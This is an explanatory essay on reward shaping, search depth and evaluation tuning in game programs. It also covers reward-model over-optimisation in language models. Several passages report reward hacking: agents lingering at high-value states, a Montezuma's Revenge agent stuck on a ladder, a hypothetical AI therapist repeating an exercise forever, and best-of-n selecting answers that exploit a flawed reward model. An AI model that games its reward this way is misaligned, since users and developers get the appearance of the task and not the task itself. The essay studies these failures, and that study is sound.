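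| Course of the game | Result only | 0.05 for every move ahead | Potential, no discount | Potential, γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win on move 3 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Win on move 40 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Draw on move 40 | 0.00 | 2.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The program no longer has an incentive to stall, but without a discount it scores the two wins equally, as Samuel's program did before he shrank the scores. Shaping can't create a preference that the original reward lacks, so here the preference has to come from the discount.

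The requirement about endings is easy to overlook. In the driving example in section 2, a car that crashed halfway earned 500 points for progress and lost only 20 for the collision. The progress points are the change in a potential, the distance covered, but the car keeps them when it crashes. If the potential fell to zero at every ending, the car would lose the 500 points when it crashed and finish with −20, which is worse than parking. It would also lose its progress points on arrival, so the designer would have to set a separate reward for completing the trip.

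If there is no discount, the theorem also assumes that every way of behaving eventually ends and that no more reward can be earned afterward. Draw rules ensure that a chess game ends, but a robot may be able to go on forever without finishing its task. The potential must also depend only on the state, although *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, reports that Devlin and Kudenko extended the result in 2012 to potentials that change over time. The notes trace the idea back to work by Porteus in 1975. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that any other kind of added reward may make the agent's best policy a bad one unless the designer knows more about how the environment works.

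Klassen points out in the slides that the ideal potential is the true value of each state. With that potential, every state has a value of zero under the shaped reward, and an agent could choose well by looking one step ahead. A good chess evaluation approximates the true value, so it would make a good potential, even though it makes a bad reward. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given potential-based rewards makes the same updates throughout training as one that gets no extra rewards but starts with the potential as its first guess at the values. In effect, the designer has given the agent an estimate that it can correct through experience.

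The guarantee also holds when the objective is bad. If OpenAI had kept the points for hitting targets as the boat's reward and added a potential for progress around the course, circling the lagoon would have remained as good a policy as before. To fix this, the designers would have had to make finishing the race the reward and move everything else into the potential. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, however, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that lack the guarantee, and most studies of potential-based shaping have used grid worlds or other small systems.

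### Reward models that learn value

To use shaping, a designer has to know which numbers define the goal and which only estimate progress towards it. A reward model trained on human judgements may mix the two. Someone comparing two short clips of chess might prefer the one that ends with an extra queen, because that advantage will probably lead to a win. Neither clip contains a win, so the model learns to reward the queen.

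Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, built a small example to find out how much damage this can do. An agent moves between three states and tries to maximise its average reward per step over an unlimited number of steps. In the "common state" it earns 0. Each attempt to leave has a small probability $\epsilon$ of taking it to the "instrumental goal", where it earns $-1$ per step. From there it can stay or move on to the "terminal goal", where it receives a large reward $M$ and then returns to the common state.

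With $\epsilon = 1/15$ and $M = 20$, the best policy is to always move. Each round takes 17 steps on average, 15 of them waiting and one in each of the other two states. It earns 20 − 1 = 19, so the average reward is 19/17, or about 1.12 per step. The worst policy is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value. An agent that is already there has avoided an average wait of 15 steps, and with the best policy a step is worth 1.12, so being there is worth 15 × 1.12 = 16.8 more than being in the common state. Marklund and colleagues define a reward function that confuses the two as a mixture,

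$$\hat r = (1 - \beta)\,r + \beta V$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $V$ the value and $\beta$ the degree of confusion. (Adding a constant to $\hat r$, or multiplying it by a positive number, makes no difference.) With $\beta = 0.15$ the numbers are:

| State | True reward | Value compared with the common state | Mixed reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.8 | 1.66 |
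| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.9 | 19.83 |

The mixed reward is still far higher at the terminal goal than anywhere else. But an agent that goes round as intended averages (1.66 + 19.83)/17 = 1.26 per step, while one that stays at the instrumental goal gets 1.66. Training on the mixed reward therefore favours the worst possible policy. With these values of $\epsilon$ and $M$, the favoured policy switches at a $\beta$ of about 0.13.

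Their first theorem covers smaller amounts of confusion. For any fixed positive lower bound on $\beta$, however small, the policy that maximises the mixed reward earns the worst possible average of −1 once $M is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. In the 2025 extended version, Marklund and colleagues prove this for $\epsilon < \beta/3$ and $M > 9/\beta^2$. These bounds were chosen for convenience in the proof and are stricter than necessary. For $\beta = 0.01$ they require a reward above 90,000, but putting other numbers into the paper's formulas shows that $M = 500$ is enough when the average wait is 200 steps.

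None of this would happen if the designer added the same values as a potential. Staying at the instrumental goal would leave the potential unchanged, so the reward would still be −1 per step.

Another theorem in the paper concerns where the confusion comes from. It assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state in which it ends. The standard training method assumes that they judge by the rewards alone. Suppose they compare two single steps that start in the same state $s_0$ and end in $s_1$ and $s_1'$. The reward of the shared starting state cancels, and the probability of choosing the first step depends only on

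$$V(s_1) - V(s_1')$$

The reward model has to reproduce these choices using differences between its own rewards. With unlimited data, and if the comparisons link all the states, it therefore learns $\hat r = V$ plus a constant, which is complete confusion ($\beta = 1$). In the three-state example, $M$ no longer has to be large to produce the worst policy. With $\epsilon = 1/15$, any $M$ above about 1.08 is enough.

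These results depend heavily on their assumptions. With longer clips, the standard method learns some combination of reward and value, which Marklund and colleagues expect would still cause severe misalignment in their example. They say their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of this kind. The theorem about slight confusion applies only to the three-state example, and they leave a more general one to future work. They expect trouble when the agent can't often return to the states with high reward but can easily linger in states that have high value and a reward well below average.

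Chess has both features, because checkmate ends the game and a winning position may last for many moves. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to use a ladder to reach a key, and completing the level ends the game. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the trained agent stayed at the top rung indefinitely. This is good evidence that the behaviour occurs, but one game can't show how common it is.

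In their more practical example, which is hypothetical, a therapist treating obsessive handwashing might first ask a patient to hold off for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI therapist trained on judgements of professional transcripts might earn reward for each short abstention, but those rewards would end once the patient was cured and stopped coming. The policy with the highest reward could therefore be to repeat the one-minute exercise forever. Marklund and colleagues accept that a well-meaning provider would notice and fix this, but worry that another intermediate goal would then cause the same trouble.

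People's judgements may also reflect something closer to shaping. Marklund and colleagues discuss a 2024 study, by Knox and others, of reward models that learn the advantage of an action, meaning how much worse it is than the best available one:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

When the designer uses the true value as the potential, the shaped reward equals the advantage on average, so an exact advantage function preserves the best policy. A stalling move has a negative advantage if it delays a discounted reward. But when the reward model learned the advantage only approximately, agents trained on it did badly in a set of test environments. Small errors can add up in a loop, as the bicycle's bonuses did.

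### Winning without hurrying

Modern engines can estimate their winning chances very well and still play aimlessly when far ahead. Suppose a Go program has a 99.9% chance of winning after any of ten moves. If it maximises only that chance, the margin of victory doesn't affect its choice, and tiny errors in the estimates may decide between a move that wins by 30 points and one that wins by half a point. Half a point is enough to win, but the program's choice gives someone studying the game a poor guide to which move was better.

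KataGo, a Go program that David Wu developed, also takes account of the margin. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, says he did this to make the program more useful for analysing human games and for playing handicap games. KataGo counts a win as +1 and a loss as −1 and adds

$$u_{\text{score}} = c \cdot \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

where $x$ is the final margin in points, $b$ is the width of the board, and $c$ sets how much the margin matters. In the main training run, Wu started with $c = 0.5$ and lowered it to 0.4 after two days. At the start of each search, KataGo sets $x_0$ to the margin that its network currently predicts, so the curve is always steepest around the expected result.

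On a full-size 19×19 board with $c = 0.4$, finishing 5 points better than predicted adds about 0.066. Finishing 50 points better adds about 0.31, less than five times as much, because the curve flattens. This limits how much the program will risk for a huge margin. The re-centring matters when KataGo is far ahead. If $x_0$ stayed at zero, improving a 60-point lead to 65 would add only 0.006, so KataGo would have little incentive to play for the extra points.

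Unlike the 0.05 per move for a material lead, this bonus depends on the final margin, so KataGo can't collect it again by prolonging the game. It does change the goal. The score term always lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so any win is worth more than any loss. When the result is uncertain, however, KataGo can trade a little safety for points. Raising the chance of winning by one percentage point is worth 0.02, so a certain gain of 5 points is worth about as much as three percentage points. In exchange, KataGo has something to play for in a game that is already decided, and Wu notes that such games can then still provide a useful training signal. (KataGo also has weaknesses that opponents have exploited, but those are errors in its estimates.)

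Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, is an open-source chess program that learned by playing against itself. Its network originally predicted the expected result of a game, and according to a later Lc0 post (2023), it has predicted separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss since February 2019. None of these numbers indicates how soon a win will come, and in won positions Lc0 tended to shuffle its pieces, much as Samuel's program had with its two kings. In version 0.25, Lc0's developers (2020) added another output, the moves-left head, which *Road to Perfection* (Haque et al., 2021) describes as a prediction of the number of plies remaining in the game. The developers hoped it would lead the search to shorter wins and reduce the shuffling.

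Samuel could count the plies to a stored win, but Lc0 often has to predict the length because the checkmate is too far away for its search to reach. According to Lc0's settings page, *Engine parameters*, the program ignores game length unless a position's score is above 0.80 or below −0.80, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Beyond those thresholds, it adds a bonus for moves that shorten a win or lengthen a loss. The bonus grows with the number of moves saved or gained, up to a default limit of 0.03. If each move saved added 0.003, for example, a win 5 moves shorter would gain 0.015, and a win 10 or more moves shorter would gain 0.03. The bonus can decide between two moves that both win easily, but a move that threw away a won game would lower the score by far more than 0.03.

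Karlson Pfannschmidt, who helped train a network with the new output, wrote in the forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?* that with suitable settings the program would favour the quickest win whenever possible, and that users would most likely see much less shuffling.

Lc0's developers can use match results to check that the bonus doesn't make the program win fewer games. The results don't measure how much a shorter game is worth, since a win in 200 moves earns the same point as a win in 50. The value of a shorter game depends on how much the people watching or paying for the computer time mind the extra 150 moves.

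## Search depth as a repair and as a source of error

A programmer who can't find the faulty term in an evaluation function can leave the function alone and make the program search deeper. Berliner couldn't do this in backgammon, because the dice made the tree too wide, but in chess it was the most successful repair for decades. For example, an evaluation function that ignores forks still scores a fork correctly if the search runs two plies deeper, because by then one of the forked pieces has been captured and no longer counts as material. Some lines even reach checkmate, where the program can score the position by the rules instead of estimating.

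### What an extra ply is worth

At the 1980 world computer chess championship, Belle, which ran on special-purpose hardware, tied with Chaos, one of the few remaining programs that examined only selected moves. Belle won the play-off convincingly. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, considered this perhaps the best evidence so far that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge. But the two programs differed in many other ways, and a play-off is a small sample.

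A cleaner test is to play a program against a copy of itself that searches one ply deeper. In early experiments of this kind, at depths of 3 to 9 plies, Belle gained about 200 points per ply on the Elo chess rating scale, where a 200-point advantage predicts a score of about 76%. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) reports that the deeper copy scored roughly 80% in several chess experiments, while in Othello and checkers each further ply helped less than the last.

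Chess turned out to have diminishing returns too, but at greater depths. In matches of 3,000 games between copies of the commercial program Fritz 6, the deeper copy's advantage fell from 169 rating points at 6 plies to 84 at 12. Its share of the points scored fell from about 73% to 62%, and more games ended in draws. *The New Chess World Champion*, written about 18 years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, estimates that doubling a computer's speed had once added 50 rating points and by then added about 30.

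These matches can't detect every fault. Both copies use the same evaluation function, so if it misjudges some type of position at every depth the copies can reach, both make the same mistake and the score hardly changes.

### The horizon effect

If a program searches to a fixed depth, a threat that its evaluation can't detect in the last position doesn't affect which move the program chooses. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, called the resulting errors the horizon effect. His thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974), contains the standard example.

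White has a bishop on a4, and a black pawn on b5 is attacking it. The bishop can retreat to b3, but Black then traps it by advancing another pawn to c4, so White will lose the bishop. If the program searches three plies and then plays out any captures, its search covers the retreat, the pawn advance, and the loss of the bishop.

The program then tries pushing a pawn to e5, attacking a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and material stays level, so Black does better to take the pawn. White then retreats the bishop to b3, which uses up the three plies. Black has no capture that wins the bishop, and the quiet advance to c4 is one ply beyond the search. The program therefore calculates that it has saved the bishop by giving up a pawn.

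On the next move the threat is still there. The program now gives up a rook for a bishop, which forces another recapture and postpones the loss again. By Shannon's values, White has lost 1 point for the pawn and 2 for the exchange, and will still lose 3 for its own bishop, for a total of 6 instead of 3. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

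He called this the negative horizon effect, because the program is putting off something bad. In the positive horizon effect, the program takes a gain too early or sees one that isn't there. In one of his examples, White has a pawn close to promotion. A three-ply search finds that pushing the pawn at once forces Black to give up a knight for it, so the program takes the knight. If White first moved the bishop to a better square, which Black can't prevent, the pawn would become a queen and Black couldn't trade the knight for it. But the promotion is beyond the search depth, so the program counts only the knight.

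Searching a fixed number of plies deeper moves the horizon but doesn't remove it. Marsland gives a position in which Black is about to lose the queen to a bishop but can block the bishop with four pawns, one after another. Each pawn uses two plies, one for the block and one for the capture. Even an 8-ply search can therefore score the position as if Black saves the queen by giving up four pawns.

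Players could exploit this. In *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, a translation of a 1983 article, Friedel (2020) describes drawing a lost endgame against a popular chess computer by declining to capture a knight that couldn't escape. Whenever the computer found that it was about to lose the knight, it gave away a pawn to delay the capture. It would have won easily if Friedel had taken the knight on the first move.

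### Quiescence search and extensions

The usual repair is to stop only in quiet positions, as Shannon had suggested. When a quiescence search reaches the normal depth limit, it goes on looking at captures and sometimes a few other forcing moves. In its simplest form, the score of a position $P$ for the side to move is

$$q(P) = \max\Big(f(P),\ \max_c\big[-q(P_c)\big]\Big)$$

where $f$ is the ordinary evaluation, $c$ runs over the available captures, and $P_c$ is the position after capture $c$. The minus sign switches to the other player's point of view. The first term lets a player decline every capture, since players don't have to capture when it is bad for them.

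Quiescence search would stop the one-ply program in section 1 from taking a defended pawn with its queen. It wouldn't help with the trapped bishop, because Black wins it with a quiet pawn move. Marsland adds that the methods of the time handled forks and threats of checkmate poorly. Programmers can include more types of moves, but the search then grows quickly, and in 1991 nobody had settled which moves to include.

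*The Nature of Minimax Search* (Beal, 1999) gives a statistical reason why stopping in quiet positions works. Beal calls a position consistent if its direct score agrees with the score from looking one ply further. If each score is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, both are wrong only 0.25% of the time. Searching captures until the material count settles is a version of this test. But it is doubtful that the errors are independent. Once the bishop has retreated to b3, the direct material count and the count after any available captures both still include White's bishop, because both leave out the same pawn move.

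Another repair is to search selected lines further than the rest. Many programs add a ply whenever a player gives check. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Richard Greenblatt's program and the one from Northwestern University extended each new best line by two plies to see whether its advantage would last. Two extra plies are enough to find the pawn move that traps the bishop. Berliner objected that the search would still miss a threat that needs two preparatory moves. Singular extensions, which the developers of Deep Thought introduced in 1988, search further where one move is much better than all the alternatives. Three years later, Marsland still described the horizon effect as unresolved and present in all programs, though less noticeable in those with a better quiescence search.

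The premature pawn push is harder to repair. It really does win a knight, so a longer search would find no refutation. The program needs some reason to expect a larger gain if it waits. Berliner wanted programs to treat a pawn that can promote as a secure advantage, and to survey the ways of using it before choosing one. His own program, CAPS-II, regularly searched selected lines to 10 plies when the best programs managed 5. It solved some deep tactical problems but played poor chess by the standards of the time.

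### When deeper search gives worse decisions

Until about 1980, almost everyone assumed that searching deeper leads to better decisions. Beal and the computer scientist Dana Nau then independently tried to prove similar claims, and found models in which searching deeper leads to worse decisions.

Beal's first model is simple enough to work through. Every position has $b$ legal moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. The evaluation says which, and is wrong with a small probability $p$, independently in each position. A fraction $k$ of positions are lost for the player to move. A position is lost exactly when all $b$ moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent, so keeping $k$ the same at every depth requires

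$$(1-k)^b = k$$

Now consider how often a one-ply search is wrong:

- If the position is lost, an error in any of the $b$ positions after it makes it look won. This happens with probability of about $bp$.
- If exactly one move wins, an error about that move makes the position look lost. This happens with probability of about $p$.
- If several moves win, a single error does no harm.

The first case occurs with probability $k$ and the second with probability $bk(1-k)^{b-1}$, which equals $bk^2/(1-k)$. The new error rate is therefore

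$$p' = k \cdot bp + \frac{bk^2}{1-k}\cdot p = \frac{bk}{1-k}\,p$$

Each ply of search multiplies the error rate by 1.24 when there are 2 moves per position and by 2.82 when there are 40. With 30 moves, about the number in chess, the multiplier is 2.63, so an evaluation that is wrong in one position out of 1,000 would be wrong in about 18 out of 1,000 after a three-ply search.

Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved a more general result about choosing moves. He considered an infinite family of regular trees and allowed the evaluation to return a range of scores, with independent, identically distributed errors. For nearly all error distributions, and all but finitely many trees in the family, the chance of choosing a correct move approaches that of picking one at random as the search gets deeper, provided it doesn't reach the end of the game. This happens because the backed-up scores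 of all the moves tend towards the same value.

For example, suppose the opponent has 30 replies to each move and the evaluation has an independent 10% chance of being wrong about each one. After a good move, all 30 replies leave the program winning, but the chance that at least one looks like a loss is $1 - 0.9^{30}$, or 96%. After a bad move to which the opponent has one winning reply, the chance is 99.5%. The program assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that looks worst for the program, so good and bad moves nearly always look equally bad.

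In practice, the evaluation may get more accurate towards the end of a game, and this seems a natural explanation for why deep search works. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, tested it on a game invented by Judea Pearl. The players start with a board of randomly placed ones and zeros and take turns cutting it in half and discarding one of the halves. If the last remaining square is a one, the player who moved last wins. The evaluation counts the ones that are left, and it gets much more accurate as the board shrinks. Nau also tried a version in which neighbouring positions have similar prospects. He assigned +1 or −1 at random to every move in the tree, and a final square was a one only if the moves leading to it added up to a positive number. With 14 moves left and one of the two available moves winning, the program chose correctly this often:

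| Search depth | Independent squares | Similar neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 6 | 57.0% | 94.6% |
| 10 | 54.2% | 97.3% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

When the squares were independent, the program did no better than chance with 12 plies of search, but was perfect with 13. The evaluation's increasing accuracy didn't offset the errors that the search accumulated. When neighbouring squares were similar, the same evaluation improved at every depth in the table.

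Beal reached the same explanation by adding clusters to his model, so that in some fraction of positions, all moves have the same true result. A player with many winning moves doesn't need the evaluation to be right about any particular one. With 16 moves per position, search reduces errors once this fraction exceeds about 0.3. Beal then checked king and pawn against king, a chess ending for which he had the exact result of every position, and found a fraction between 0.7 and 0.8.

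Chess positions usually change gradually, so neighbouring positions are similar and often have similar evaluation errors. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) describes a study of the ending with king and rook against king in which deeper search made the scores less accurate but the decisions better. The errors had shifted all the scores by a similar amount, which left the order of the moves mostly intact.

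Searching deeper sometimes leads to worse moves in chess too. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found harmful lookahead in all three games they tested: two chess endings, a modified version of the African board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, in which one player slides numbered tiles into order. According to Zuckerman and colleagues, it affected 5.5% to 9.2% of positions in the chess endings and 19.7% in the 8-puzzle. In kalah it occurred throughout the game when there were enough moves to choose from. Harmful lookahead was more likely when there were more moves available, when scores were coarser, and when neighbouring positions were less similar.

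Zuckerman and colleagues also argue that every game either side can win must have places where searching one ply deeper makes the estimate worse. With two moves and a 10% error rate, looking one ply ahead is wrong 1% of the time if both moves win, 9% if one wins, and 19% if both lose. In the last case the player's choice doesn't matter, but the bad estimate can cause errors higher up the tree. Their modified search tracks each score's expected error and stops where going deeper would increase it. It beat ordinary minimax in a version of kalah with a lot of pathology. To use it, a programmer has to know roughly how often the evaluation is wrong.

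### Picking the most overrated option

Part of this trouble arises whenever someone picks the highest of several noisy scores, even without an opponent. Suppose 16 options are all equally good, and each score is the true worth plus an independent error from a standard normal distribution. The highest score belongs to the option with the largest error. For $n$ options, the average of that largest error is

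$$m_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi(x)$ the probability that one error is below $x$. For 16 options it comes to about 1.77, so the chosen option is overrated by 1.77 standard deviations on average, although a typical score is not biased at all. With 2 options the figure is 0.56, and with 1,000 it is 3.24.

Errors that all the options share don't affect the choice. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the chosen option's error exceeds the average error by only $1.77\sqrt{1-0.9}$, or 0.56. This is why a shift common to all the scores did so little damage in the rook ending.

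Overrating can even help. Beal mentions experiments with Martin Smith in which minimax search improved play even when the evaluations were random numbers. The likely reason is that a player with more moves gets to choose from more random numbers. If the numbers are standard normal, the best of 30 averages 2.04, while the best of 5 averages 1.16. The search therefore favours positions with many legal moves, which is some advantage in chess.

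Picking the highest-scoring option usually helps when the options really differ in worth. If their true worths vary with a standard deviation of 1, as the errors do, the best-scoring of 16 options has an average true worth of 1.25 and is overrated by the same amount. With 1,000 options, both figures rise to 2.29. Adding options therefore makes the top score overstate true worth by more, but the choice itself keeps improving. More selection makes the choice worse only if large errors tend to occur with bad options, or are much more common than a normal distribution allows.

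Suppose a score is exactly right except that one option in 1,000 contains something that earns it a score of 10, although its true worth is −5. The other options vary as before:

| Number of options | Chance of at least one such option | Average winning score | Average true worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.90 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.22 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 7.51 | −1.97 |

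### Keeping the answer a reward model prefers

Developers of language models make this kind of choice when they use best-of-$n$ sampling. The language model writes $n$ answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the developers keep the one with the highest score. This requires no further training of the language model. It resembles a one-ply search by a player with $n$ moves and no opponent. A larger $n$ widens the search without making it deeper.

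Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as $n$ grows. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been very expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then selected answers with a proxy and scored those answers with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern they called over-optimisation.

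They measured the strength of the selection by how far it moves the distribution of answers away from the language model's ordinary output. The standard measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-$n$ is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score, measured from its starting level, fitted the curve

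$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, for example, the best choice would be about 150 answers, and at 60,000 the gain would be a third lower than at the peak. When they trained the language model on the proxy with reinforcement learning instead, the fit was $d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$. Larger proxies and more labels delayed the decline or made it milder.

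The gold model was a stand-in for people, so the experiment leaves out any errors in the gold model's own judgments compared with theirs. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had already found a similar peak in school mathematics, where answers can be checked against a key. They trained a network to judge whether a solution was correct, and used it to choose among many attempts. Accuracy improved up to about 400 attempts per problem and then declined, which they attributed to the search finding wrong solutions that the network judged correct.

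Two papers from 2025 analyse the problem mathematically and propose remedies. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of selection methods including best-of-$n$, the true reward typically rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. Their procedure, HedgeTune, looks for the setting, such as the value of $n$, at which the true reward peaks. This requires true rewards for a sample of answers, much as a chess programmer needs game results to tell when a deeper search has stopped helping.

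Huang, Block and colleagues, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-$n$ with an imperfect reward model can get worse when $n$ is large. Their alternative keeps an answer with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, and never keeps one below it. An extreme score therefore makes an answer more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. In the example with scores of 10, a threshold of 0.95 would select the bad options about 9% of the time, however many answers the model wrote. The average true worth would be 1.25, which is far better than best-of-1,000 but worse than the 1.66 from best-of-16, so a developer who already knew a good value of $n$ would do better with best-of-$n$. The alternative is useful to developers who don't know the best value of $n$, because Huang and colleagues prove that it doesn't get worse with more samples.

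Both remedies limit how hard the developers select on a flawed score, while a deeper chess search changes what the program scores. Instead of the position after White's move, the program scores later positions that are easier to judge because an exchange is over or the game has ended. Writing 1,000 answers instead of 16 doesn't make any of them easier to judge. Running a program or checking a proof does, and more samples can then keep helping for much longer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a model attempt real software repairs and used the projects' tests to decide which attempts succeeded. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. They had no such check for some mathematics problems, so they chose answers by majority vote or with a reward model. There the gains levelled off after a few hundred samples, even though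 the model kept producing correct solutions to more of the problems.

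## Tuning on expert moves

A deeper search leaves the weights of an evaluation function as they were. To correct the weights, a programmer needs evidence about which positions are good, and strong players have left plenty of it in published games. Samuel began by using such games as a yardstick. His checkers program went through games between masters and, at every turn, scored the legal moves before following the book. He counted the alternatives that the program had scored below the masters' moves, $L$, and those it had scored above them, $H$, and calculated

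$$C = \frac{L - H}{L + H}$$

Suppose a master's move had eight alternatives, and the program scored six of them lower than the master's move and two higher. Then $C$ is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. A program that always prefers the master's move gets 1, and one whose scores are unrelated to the master's choices gets about 0. When Samuel tested hand-picked formulas for an early version of the program, the worst got 0.2. The best, which he adopted, got about 0.6, so it still scored about one alternative in five above the master's move.

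At that stage Samuel used the books only to choose between formulas. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) described a program that learned its weights from the books. He had about 250,000 positions from master play on magnetic tape, mostly from drawn games. From decisive games he used only the winner's moves. The program could study 300 to 600 book moves a minute, compared with about one a minute when it learned by playing.

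Samuel calculated $C$ for each feature separately and used it as that feature's weight. If control of the centre was lower after 70% of the alternatives than after the master's move, and higher after 30%, its weight was 0.4. This method is quick, but it gives each feature the weight that would be right if it were the only one. When two features measure almost the same thing, both get the full weight, so the program counts it twice.

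Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT, suggested letting features interact by looking up a small group of them in a table that holds a separate score for every combination of their values. Samuel developed this into several layers of tables. On the same book moves, the weighted sum levelled off at a $C$ of 0.26, while the tables reached 0.48. He now counted ties against the program, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier 0.6. Without any search, the tables ranked the master's move first 38% of the time and second 26%.

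### Comparison training

Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, first trained a backgammon network on scores that an expert had given to individual moves. His paper *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* gives two reasons for abandoning the scores. The first is that experts don't normally think in numbers. The second is that nobody has time to score all the obviously bad moves, and a network that never sees bad moves tends to give every move a high score. An expert's choices are much easier to collect, because you only have to record the expert playing. Each move shows that the expert preferred it to every other legal move.

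Comparison training adjusts the weights so that the expert's move scores above the alternatives. Tesauro's network received two positions and learned to output which was better. An unrestricted network might rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Tesauro prevented this by building his network from two mirror-image halves, each of which reduces one position to a single number. Comparing these numbers can't produce a cycle, and a program can use either half by itself as an ordinary evaluation function.

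Tesauro trained the new network on 400 games in which he had played both sides. In the largest category of positions, the old network had agreed with his choice 58% of the time, and the new one agreed 65% of the time on positions he had kept out of training. The win rate rose from 59% to 64% against Gammontool, a commercial program, and from about 35% to 42% against Tesauro himself. The new network had about 300 weights, while the old one had 8,000. The old network had made an atrocious blunder in about every other game, often for no reason Tesauro could find. The new one's mistakes were rarer and easier to understand.

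Tesauro later applied the method to part of the evaluation function of Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, whose developers had set most of its weights by hand. Gomboc, Buro and Marsland report in *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance* that expert positions showed the 1996 version gave too little weight to king safety. The team raised those weights before the 1997 rematch with Garry Kasparov, and later analysis indicated that the change was important.

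In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, Kunihito Hoki used comparison training to tune his program Bonanza, which won the 2006 World Computer Shogi Championship. Most of the top shogi programs then adopted the method. Hoki's version minimises a sum over all the alternatives to the experts' moves:

$$J = \sum \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(f_{\text{alt}} - f_{\text{exp}})}}$$

Here $f_{\text{alt}}$ is the score of an alternative, $f_{\text{exp}}$ is the score of the expert's move, and $a$ is a positive number that sets how steep the curve is. An alternative that scores far below the expert's move adds almost nothing to $J$, and one that scores far above it adds almost 1. So $J$ is a smoothed version of Samuel's $H$, the number of alternatives that the program scores higher than the expert's move. Because no alternative can add more than 1, a single blunder by an expert has limited influence.

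### One update

Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison Training for Computer Chinese Chess*, used a simpler rule, which changes the weights only when the program disagrees with the expert. Let $x(s_1)$ be the features of the position after the expert's move, and let $S$ be the set of alternatives that currently score higher. The new weights are

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s_i \in S}\big(x(s_1) - x(s_i)\big)$$

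Suppose an evaluation function has two features, material and mobility, with weights of 300 per pawn and 30 per extra legal move. The expert's move keeps material level and gives White six more legal moves than Black. The only alternative wins a pawn but leaves White with two fewer legal moves than Black.

| | Material | Mobility | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert's move | 0 | +6 | 180 | 228 |
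| Alternative | +1 | −2 | 240 | 223 |

The alternative scores higher, so the program subtracts the alternative's features from those of the expert's move, which gives −1 for material and +8 for mobility. It adds these differences to the weights, which become 299 and 38. The expert's move now scores 5 points higher than the alternative. The gap has moved by 65 points, the sum of the squared differences, 1² + 8². The new weights also change how the program will play in other positions, because about eight extra moves now make up for a pawn, down from ten.

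If the expert was wrong, this update makes the program slightly worse. To reduce the effect of any single move, Tseng and colleagues averaged all the weights the program had used during a pass through the data and started the next pass from that average.

### Comparing positions at the end of a search

The position right after a move can be misleading, for the same reason that a one-ply search takes a defended pawn with its queen. Suppose an expert gives up a pawn and wins a knight two plies later. Right after the sacrifice, the expert is a pawn down. If the program learns from that position, it will lower the weight of a pawn or raise the weight of whatever else changed, even though the sacrifice wins material overall.

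The remedy is to search from each move first, then compare the positions at the end of the best lines of play found for both sides. In the example, the position for the expert's move now reflects the capture of the knight, so material may already explain the choice, in which case the weights can stay as they are. The evaluation function also has to score positions like these in a real game. Samuel had done something similar whenever a capture was pending. However, the program has to search again as the weights change, because the best lines may change too.

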